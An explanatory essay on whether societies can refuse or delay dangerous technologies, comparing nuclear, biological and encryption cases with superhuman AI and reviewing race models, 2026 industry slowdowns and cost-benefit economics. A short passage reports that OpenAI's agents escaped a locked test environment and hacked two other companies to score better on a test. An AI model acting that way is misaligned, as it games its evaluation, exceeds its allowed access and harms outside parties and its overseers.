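Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence that countries sometimes give up a technology despite its great advantages. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them.

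Governments had several reasons to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most of the world's countries promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. The superpowers pressured their allies but also offered them protection. For West Germany or South Korea, an American promise of defence was a partial substitute for nuclear weapons, although Barnett and colleagues say the weapons have none. A country that could rely on neither allies nor goodwill had more reason to build a bomb, as North Korea did.

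All these governments gave up a weapon that others already had. Nobody prevented the first bomb, which the United States built in secret during a war, partly because it feared Germany would build one first. If the danger comes from the first superhuman AI, limiting how many countries copy it would come too late.

The taboo against biological weapons is stronger, but it has been broken more seriously. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons to fall back on and its officials doubted that germs were of much military use. A 1972 treaty banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, and no country now openly has a programme. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk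 and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and it was only in 1992 that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth.

The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet government could therefore benefit from other countries' restraint while ignoring the ban itself. The ban has still had some value, since it kept most governments from pursuing the weapons and made them shameful to own. But for two decades the world's most important agreement against a technology failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most.

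### Encryption that crossed the border

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. It wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages, so it generally let companies export only weak versions, with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough that a French student using idle computers found one in eight days in 1995.

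The controls failed in other ways too. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years without bringing charges. Supporters then printed the program's code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and online shops needed encryption that worked. A federal court ruled that code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

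This attempt failed partly because software is easy to copy, as is a trained AI model. But it failed mainly because almost everyone outside the government wanted the technology and thought the controls were the danger. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, largely shared the fear behind their rules. Governments will find it much easier to restrict superhuman AI if the people who can build it fear it too.

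### Collections of cases

Several researchers have gathered cases like these to find out how common restraint is. Grace lists economically valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed greatly for safety or ethical reasons. Besides some of the cases above, the list includes fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs and a good deal of medical research. For about thirty years, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people think.

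Grace also uses penicillin to show how weak those forces can be. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay is evidence against the idea that inventions always arrive promptly, but it is less relevant to AI, which already attracts enormous investment.

AI Impacts applied a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. Heninger investigated three: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. Solar geoengineering would mean spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but scientists and activists have blocked even small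 experiments. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Such trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

The sums forgone were huge, but Korzekwa doubts that anyone in particular was tempted by them. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no company could collect the trillions. Pfizer would have gained little by selling its vaccine two months earlier, because demand was not going to disappear. Korzekwa thinks this is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects AI companies to find it easier to keep the value they create.

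The cases do show how restraint can sustain itself. An official who approves a dangerous trial is blamed if it goes wrong, but not for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Taboos among scientists can also work, though they may depend on a few respected people. Climate scientists mostly avoided geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an influential member of the field, published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

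Maas has the longest list, with about 160 candidates, but many are not examples of restraint. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it earlier. England went without mechanical sawmills for centuries because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas found only a few cases in which people seem to have stopped mainly because of the risks, a treaty, their country's reputation or public pressure. The rest are evidence that technologies often fail to appear, not that people can deliberately refuse one.

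AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* puts the length of most known global pauses on technologies at about fifty years. Heninger argues that stopping AI for that long would not require a world government, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom reappears elsewhere. One reader replied that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, far sooner than with a nuclear reactor. Politicians who stopped AI would therefore be giving up something that voters and investors could already see.

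### The missing records

We cannot learn from these collections how often restraint succeeds, because a rejected technology may leave only a memo in a closed archive, rather than the products, patents and sometimes ruins that a built one leaves. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate restraint. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but few people know that its co-inventor Edward Teller also planned a bomb, never built, that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When people do hear of such a project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked.

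Some technologies that people seem to have refused also had practical shortcomings. Maas attributes the early electric car's failure to fashion, since American drivers came to see petrol cars as more manly, but batteries were also poor for most of the twentieth century. A historian who calls something a refusal has to show that the technology would have been worth having, which is hard when no one has ever used it.

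The gaps in the record also hide failures. A list of arms control successes written in 1985 would probably have included the ban on biological weapons, because the Soviet programme was still secret. Researchers who look for restraint will also find it, just as Barnett and colleagues found inevitability by looking at simultaneous inventions. Calculating a success rate would require a list of every serious attempt to stop a technology, including those that failed, and no such list exists.

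The same problem affects AI. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that outsiders can see little of the decisions developers make before releasing a system, including decisions not to build one.

### Where superhuman AI falls

Without a success rate, the best guide is to compare superhuman AI with the six cases on the features that seem to have mattered.

| Technology | Advantage at stake | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Capable actors | Result |
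|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | Some, such as insulin from pigs | Low | Few laboratories | Pause of seven months, then rules |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Good | Low until a birth | Many laboratories | Refused since 1997 |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Good | High | Dozens of countries | Refused by some for decades |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Partial, through allies | Fairly high | Dozens of countries | Nine countries have them |
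| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Good for nuclear powers | Low | Many countries | Ban since 1972, with a major breach |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | Poor | Very low | Anyone with a computer | Controls failed within a decade |
| Superhuman AI | Possibly the largest ever, if controllable | Partial | Moderate for now | Few for now | Undecided |

The potential advantage of superhuman AI is the feature that makes restraint hardest. Superhuman AI could be worth more than anything else in the table, and companies earn money from the weaker systems they build on the way to it. Maas observes that governments found it easier to drop projects that were far from completion and had nothing useful to sell in the meantime. But Grace argues that if superhuman AI would probably destroy its makers, they have no good reason to build it.

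Substitutes exist for some of what people want from superhuman AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), which argues for a ban, says that people could keep today's chatbots and that specialised medical AI could continue under supervision. This might satisfy patients and office workers, but it would not satisfy a general who expects to face a superhuman opponent.

AI development is easier to detect than germs but harder to detect than reactors. The most advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips in big data centres, which inspectors could find. Korzekwa warns that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips needed.

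The small number of capable actors is the feature of AI that most favours delaying or refusing it. Only a few companies can train the leading models, and AI Impacts points out that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few firms can do the most advanced work. A government that wanted to act would have to deal with far fewer organisations than the opponents of encryption did. Acting is likely to get harder as chips become cheaper and knowledge spreads.

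Overall, superhuman AI looks most like nuclear weapons. This is partly encouraging, because restraint on nuclear weapons has worked much better than people expected. But it has worked by keeping the number of countries that have them small, at nine. Korzekwa notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built, so that two power plants were about twice as worrying as one. A single superhuman system might endanger everyone, and in that case limiting the technology to nine countries would still be a failure.

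### Restraint by AI companies in 2026

AI companies have recently held back some of their own work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that it decided against general release because the model's capabilities had increased so much. The main worry was hacking, so Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners to use for cyber defence. It later extended access to several hundred organisations that work on infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

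On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

This was a managed release with a short delay for the public. Anthropic did not go back on a refusal, because it had said in April that it eventually wanted customers to use such models at scale, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted at the time. The delay gave defenders a head start, as intended. It also shows how briefly a company may hold back a product it wants to sell. OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported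 that the company announced a broad release of its Astra model but initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

The second case concerns withheld knowledge. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret, and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two new attacks, but neither affected any system in use.

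The companies did the research but refused to publish it. In their statement, they defend the research on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and that slowing down would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. This, too, is a managed release, in which the public gets the warning and a few people get the details. Around 1940, Leo Szilard and other nuclear physicists similarly arranged to keep results out of journals so that they would not help Germany. Szilard was also urging the American government to support the research. This kind of secrecy can slow rivals while the work continues at home.

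The research itself may have been paused, which would be a delay in the stronger sense. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it after they told the National Security Agency that they could plausibly break widely used encryption with enough computing power. It was unclear whether all of them paused. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public. If so, officials are already refusing or delaying some AI systems, and the public can't judge whether they are choosing the right ones.

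## How competition between developers can override a shared preference for caution

A company can hold back a model for a few weeks on its own, but a longer delay depends on what its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but doubted that anyone could easily enforce a deal for both sides to slow down. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard when each company would rather slow down if the others did.

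### Two companies, two games

In a simple example, two companies each choose whether to develop AI cautiously or to race. Each company's score combines profit and safety. If both are cautious, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because the technology is more dangerous and neither gains an advantage. A company that is cautious while its rival races gets 1, because it loses customers and is still exposed to the risks of whatever its rival builds. The kind of game they are in depends on the score for a company that races while its rival is cautious.

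| What the company does | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Is cautious | 4 | 1 |
| Races, if racing alone pays well | 5 | 2 |
| Races, if racing alone pays badly | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two companies each choose between racing and being cautious. If its rival is cautious, a company gets 5 by racing and 4 by being cautious. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the position of American AI companies in these terms.

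Now suppose racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because it is dangerous. Each company should then do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the chance that the rival is cautious is *p*, caution is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is therefore better when *p* is more than 50%. A company that puts the chance at 40% expects 2.2 from caution and 2.4 from racing, so it races.

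Game theorists call this second case an assurance game. Two companies can end up racing only because they don't trust each other. But a promise helps more here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither company wants to break the promise as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, they are in an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing, since it would gain most if its rivals stopped and it kept going.

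### Is AI an arms race?

Grace argues that people who call AI an arms race are often thinking of the wrong game. In Grace's model of an ordinary arms race, each side can spend one unit on weapons, and the side with more weapons takes all ten of the other's units. A side that builds alone gains nine units, and if both build, each loses one. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

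In what Grace calls a suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds the technology, and each builder loses one more by building it. A lone builder therefore loses eleven units, whereas neither side loses anything if neither builds. Even if a rival builds, the other side has no reason to join in, because doing so would only add to its losses.

Few people are sure that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so Grace also considers a 50% chance of disaster. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one side builds, it loses 1 on average, and the other loses 10 because either the disaster happens or the builder wins. If both build, each loses 6 on average. Each side's best choice is now to do what the other side does.

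In the same set-up, building is always better when the chance of disaster is below 45%, as in an ordinary arms race, and never better when it is above 90%. Between those levels, each side should do whatever the other does, but at a 50% chance of disaster, a side should abstain only if it is more than 80% confident that the other will too.

Grace made up these numbers to illustrate the argument, and set the loss from a rival's victory equal to the loss from a disaster, at ten units each. Most people, however, would rather see a foreign company win than see humanity die out. If a disaster cost a hundred units and nothing else changed, a side that trusted its rival to abstain should abstain too once the risk of disaster passed about 8%, rather than 45%. But a side whose rival was already building should still build at any risk up to 90%, because abstaining would no longer remove the danger.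 A greater fear of disaster therefore makes joint restraint much easier to maintain, but does little to end a race that has already begun.

Grace also tried models in which developers divide their effort between speed and safety, and in which some of the safety work helps their rivals. In one example, uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other developer should still put all its effort into safety, even though this means giving up a 50% chance of finishing first. The rival gets half the benefit of that safety work, and making the rival's AI safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the work, and Grace stresses that small changes to the assumptions can change the answer.

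People who still favour racing often reply that it matters who wins, because a careless or tyrannical winner might do lasting harm even with an AI that worked. Grace doubts that foreign values are so much worse than local ones, if the winner can control the AI at all. But a developer can want to stay ahead without thinking badly of foreigners. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how its builders train it, what safeguards they add, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He means this as a reason for care, but it also gives developers a reason not to fall behind if they think they are more careful than their rivals, as most probably do.

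### A race to the precipice

In these games, a developer is either cautious or not, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models degrees of caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

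A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ is 2, two teams with full enmity that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, both stay completely safe. If one team cut its safety from 100% to 99%, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a percentage point of risk, for an overall loss of half a point that cancels out the gain. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the loss is smaller while the gain is the same, and the teams keep cutting until safety falls to 40%.

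Armstrong and colleagues work out the result for teams that know nothing, teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
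| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make a disaster more likely here. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than taking risks. Weak teams take the most risks in this case, and extra competitors make a weak team less likely to win.

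Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to drop enough precautions that overtaking it isn't worth the risk. At full enmity, its safety level equals the size of its lead, so a team that leads by 0.3 runs a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that know they are nearly tied take very high risks, which they would not take if they didn't know how close the race was. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that when enmity is high, it may be safer for teams to keep what they know to themselves, though they add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

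### When developers can respond to each other

The teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, whereas real companies watch each other for years and can speed up or slow down. A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that can change speed at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

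If the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing at every stage is no longer stable, but both firms can advance no faster than safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. In the middle range, either can happen. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth and also loses business to its faster-improving rival, a loss that both firms avoid if they slow down together. Two firms can therefore keep pacing at a level of risk too low to make either of them leave a race. With one set of numbers from the paper, firms can keep pacing once the risk reaches 0.5, but can stay stuck in a race until it exceeds 1.

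Developers can be stuck racing even when slowing down would hurt them only slightly. In one worked example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along, yet it still prefers to race. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. Managers who minded harm to the rest of the world would find it easier to slow down.

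Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of seeing a rival's progress. If firms can see each other's progress only when a product is released, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay allows a bigger lead. For some intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

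The two results concern different kinds of knowledge, so they conflict less than they seem to. A team that knows how close its rival is has a reason to take chances. If a team can quickly detect that a rival has broken a truce, it can respond, which gives the rival less reason to break it. A company might publish evidence that it has slowed down without revealing how good its best model is, though this may be hard in practice.

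*Racing to Ruin* also considers trust between firms, using a model in which a firm that stops developing can't start again. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both eventually stop. If they find out only after a very long delay, they may both race until disaster comes. The same is true with shorter delays if each firm strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who would never stop. With moderate trust, better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm is tempted to keep developing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

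### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

People inside the industry say they feel this pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

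Some companies had already allowed for competition in their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. The revision lets OpenAI lower a requirement if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. The rationale was that Anthropic would add little risk if another developer was already creating a serious danger. If Anthropic used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

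These clauses make a promise to be cautious conditional on others being cautious. That is sensible in an assurance game, and it resembles a strategy that Fudenberg and Koh show can keep two firms pacing, in which each races if the other ever does. But the threat only works on a rival that values everyone else's caution. A reckless company would not be deterred, and its recklessness could release all the others from their commitments. The clauses are evidence that companies expected to come under pressure, but they don't show that companies gave in to it.

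On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had already written that democracies could slow down only as much as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allowed, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This makes caution depend on the progress of Chinese developers, who had not joined the discussion.

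Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. They list competition, profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in record amounts.

Officials may respond to the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that some might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation to make the next one safe.

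Competition has not always overridden caution. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score better on a test. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In September he put off the company's share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

The clearest case is Anthropic's. In late November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. ABC News reported the decision in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares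 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay was a real sacrifice, since it would use up half of a three-month lead. It counts against the idea that a company has to race. But Anthropic had recently been making unusually fast progress, and a company in front can slow down more safely than one that is behind. The delay was also shorter than the lead over China that Amodei had named as the limit in September. The events of 2026 don't settle whether a company would keep waiting after a rival had overtaken it.

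### What would change the game

People who want to end a race can try to make racing alone less attractive, or make each developer more confident that the others will hold back.

Grace compares very dangerous AI to sand, which people everywhere avoid eating without a treaty. If everyone believed that building superhuman AI would probably kill them, accurate information would be almost enough to stop it. Some insiders are moving in that direction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies shared safety standards. But people can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether a particular model is.

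Caution is also easier when losing the race would be bearable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, if the race ends safely, the loser is worse off than the winner by an amount that can be small or large. A country that expected to share in the benefits of a rival's AI would have less reason to take risks to build it first.

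Companies could use common tests to agree on when to stop. Lawfare describes a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers are told about the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have met agreed safety standards. Pausing together would protect the companies' business, but it might be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company could avoid the risk of being sued by pausing alone, but it might then lose business. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust action may discourage even cooperation that plainly helps the public, and looks for ways to change the policy.

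Verification would make developers more confident in each other. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) defines it as the ability of one party to attest to what another has done, for example how it trained a model. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that verification only has to be fast enough that nobody can build a decisive lead in secret. But Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect it to be harder than in traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026).

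Regulation could start with the chip makers because there are few of them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments cap how much computing developers use, require them to report it, and have chip makers build the limits into the chips. Inspectors would then have to watch a few suppliers instead of every programmer, at least while superhuman AI needs so many chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks of such a deal. The United States would risk its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Supporters of the deal think racing would be worse, but a country has to accept these drawbacks at the start, when it is least sure that its rivals will do the same.

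### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal does not depend on trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might secretly corrupt a rival's training run or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. States would have a strong motive to act because a hostile power in control of superhuman AI, or an AI that had escaped control, would threaten their survival. In terms of the two-company game, the threat of sabotage would reduce the reward for racing alone until it was not worth pursuing.

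Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this position, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

The main objection is that the threat depends on a judgement that states may be unable to make. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but a state that wants to stop superhuman AI has to strike first, and has to decide from outside whether an ordinary-looking training run has become a bid for dominance. It risks losing to its rival if it waits too long and starting a war over an ordinary AI system if it acts too early. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" that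 have no purely technical fix.

Leaders who threaten sabotage may also lose their nerve. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the threat only has to be plausible, since even a small chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars might make a government hesitate. But a government that fears sabotage could also hide its data centres or put them underground, and its rivals would then know less about what it was doing.

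Even if deterrence worked, it would mainly stop one state from getting far ahead of the others. Two countries that watched each other closely and advanced at the same speed might both build superhuman AI without either ever having a reason to strike.

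## How the costs and benefits of building superhuman AI are weighed

Whether developers should race or hold back depends on how much superhuman AI would be worth and how likely it is to end in disaster. The game theorists mostly assumed numbers for both. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much risk people should accept for a given benefit, and their answers range from almost nothing to 97%. The answers differ because of disagreements about what the benefit is worth and whose lives count, so agreeing on how dangerous AI is would not narrow the range.

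### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built the best-known model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In it, an AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but has some chance each year of killing everyone. People decide only how long to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that any survivors keep the higher consumption for ever.

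Jones compares growth with danger by putting a value on a year of life. Americans typically value the life of a 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption. If it also brings a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and people should keep running it. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should switch the AI off at once.

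As people get richer, they value extra consumption less compared with staying alive. They should stop building superhuman AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of death. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they should stop when that value has risen from six to ten.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

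Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". They are there to show how the trade-off works.

### Why curvature matters so much

A simplified version of the model, with a single gamble, makes the role of curvature easier to see. Suppose that superhuman AI either kills everyone or multiplies consumption by a factor *g*, and that nothing changes if nobody builds it. Let *v* be the value of a year of life in units of yearly consumption. With logarithmic utility, life today is worth *v* and life after a success is worth *v* + ln *g*. If *p* is the chance of extinction, people should accept the gamble when (1 − *p*)(*v* + ln *g*) is greater than *v*. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

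*p* = ln *g* / (*v* + ln *g*)

If *v* is 6 and AI makes people ten times richer, the highest acceptable risk is 2.3 / 8.3, or about 28%. With relative risk aversion of 2, the utility of consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c*, where today's consumption is 1. Life is then worth 6 today and 6.9 after a tenfold gain, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%.

The gap widens as the promised gain grows:

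| Gain in consumption | Relative risk aversion 1 (logarithmic) | Relative risk aversion 2 | Relative risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | Up to 100% | 14% | 8% |

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. With relative risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed 7, and the average American already has 6. Even unlimited wealth would add at most one unit, which doesn't justify more than a one-in-seven chance of losing everything. Unless utility is close to logarithmic, someone who expects AI to make people extremely rich has no better case for taking large risks than someone who expects a tenfold gain.

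Jones finds it unappealing that, with logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. He notes that much of economics assumes the value of extra consumption declines faster than that. But either assumption is an extrapolation, because nobody has observed how people behave when they are 55 times richer than Americans are today. Economists also estimate the value of a life largely from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job, so applying it to large risks is an extrapolation too. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would probably not accept $2.8 million for a 28% chance.

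### Longer lives

A more realistic model in the same paper has two further features. The economy grows by 2% a year even without the AI, and the AI might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it could halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest one-off risks of extinction that he finds acceptable:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
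|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

With relative risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth justifies only a 7% risk of extinction, half the figure in the simplified version, because people would become much richer even without the AI. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk to about 30%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra possessions do. Jones describes gains in life expectancy as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

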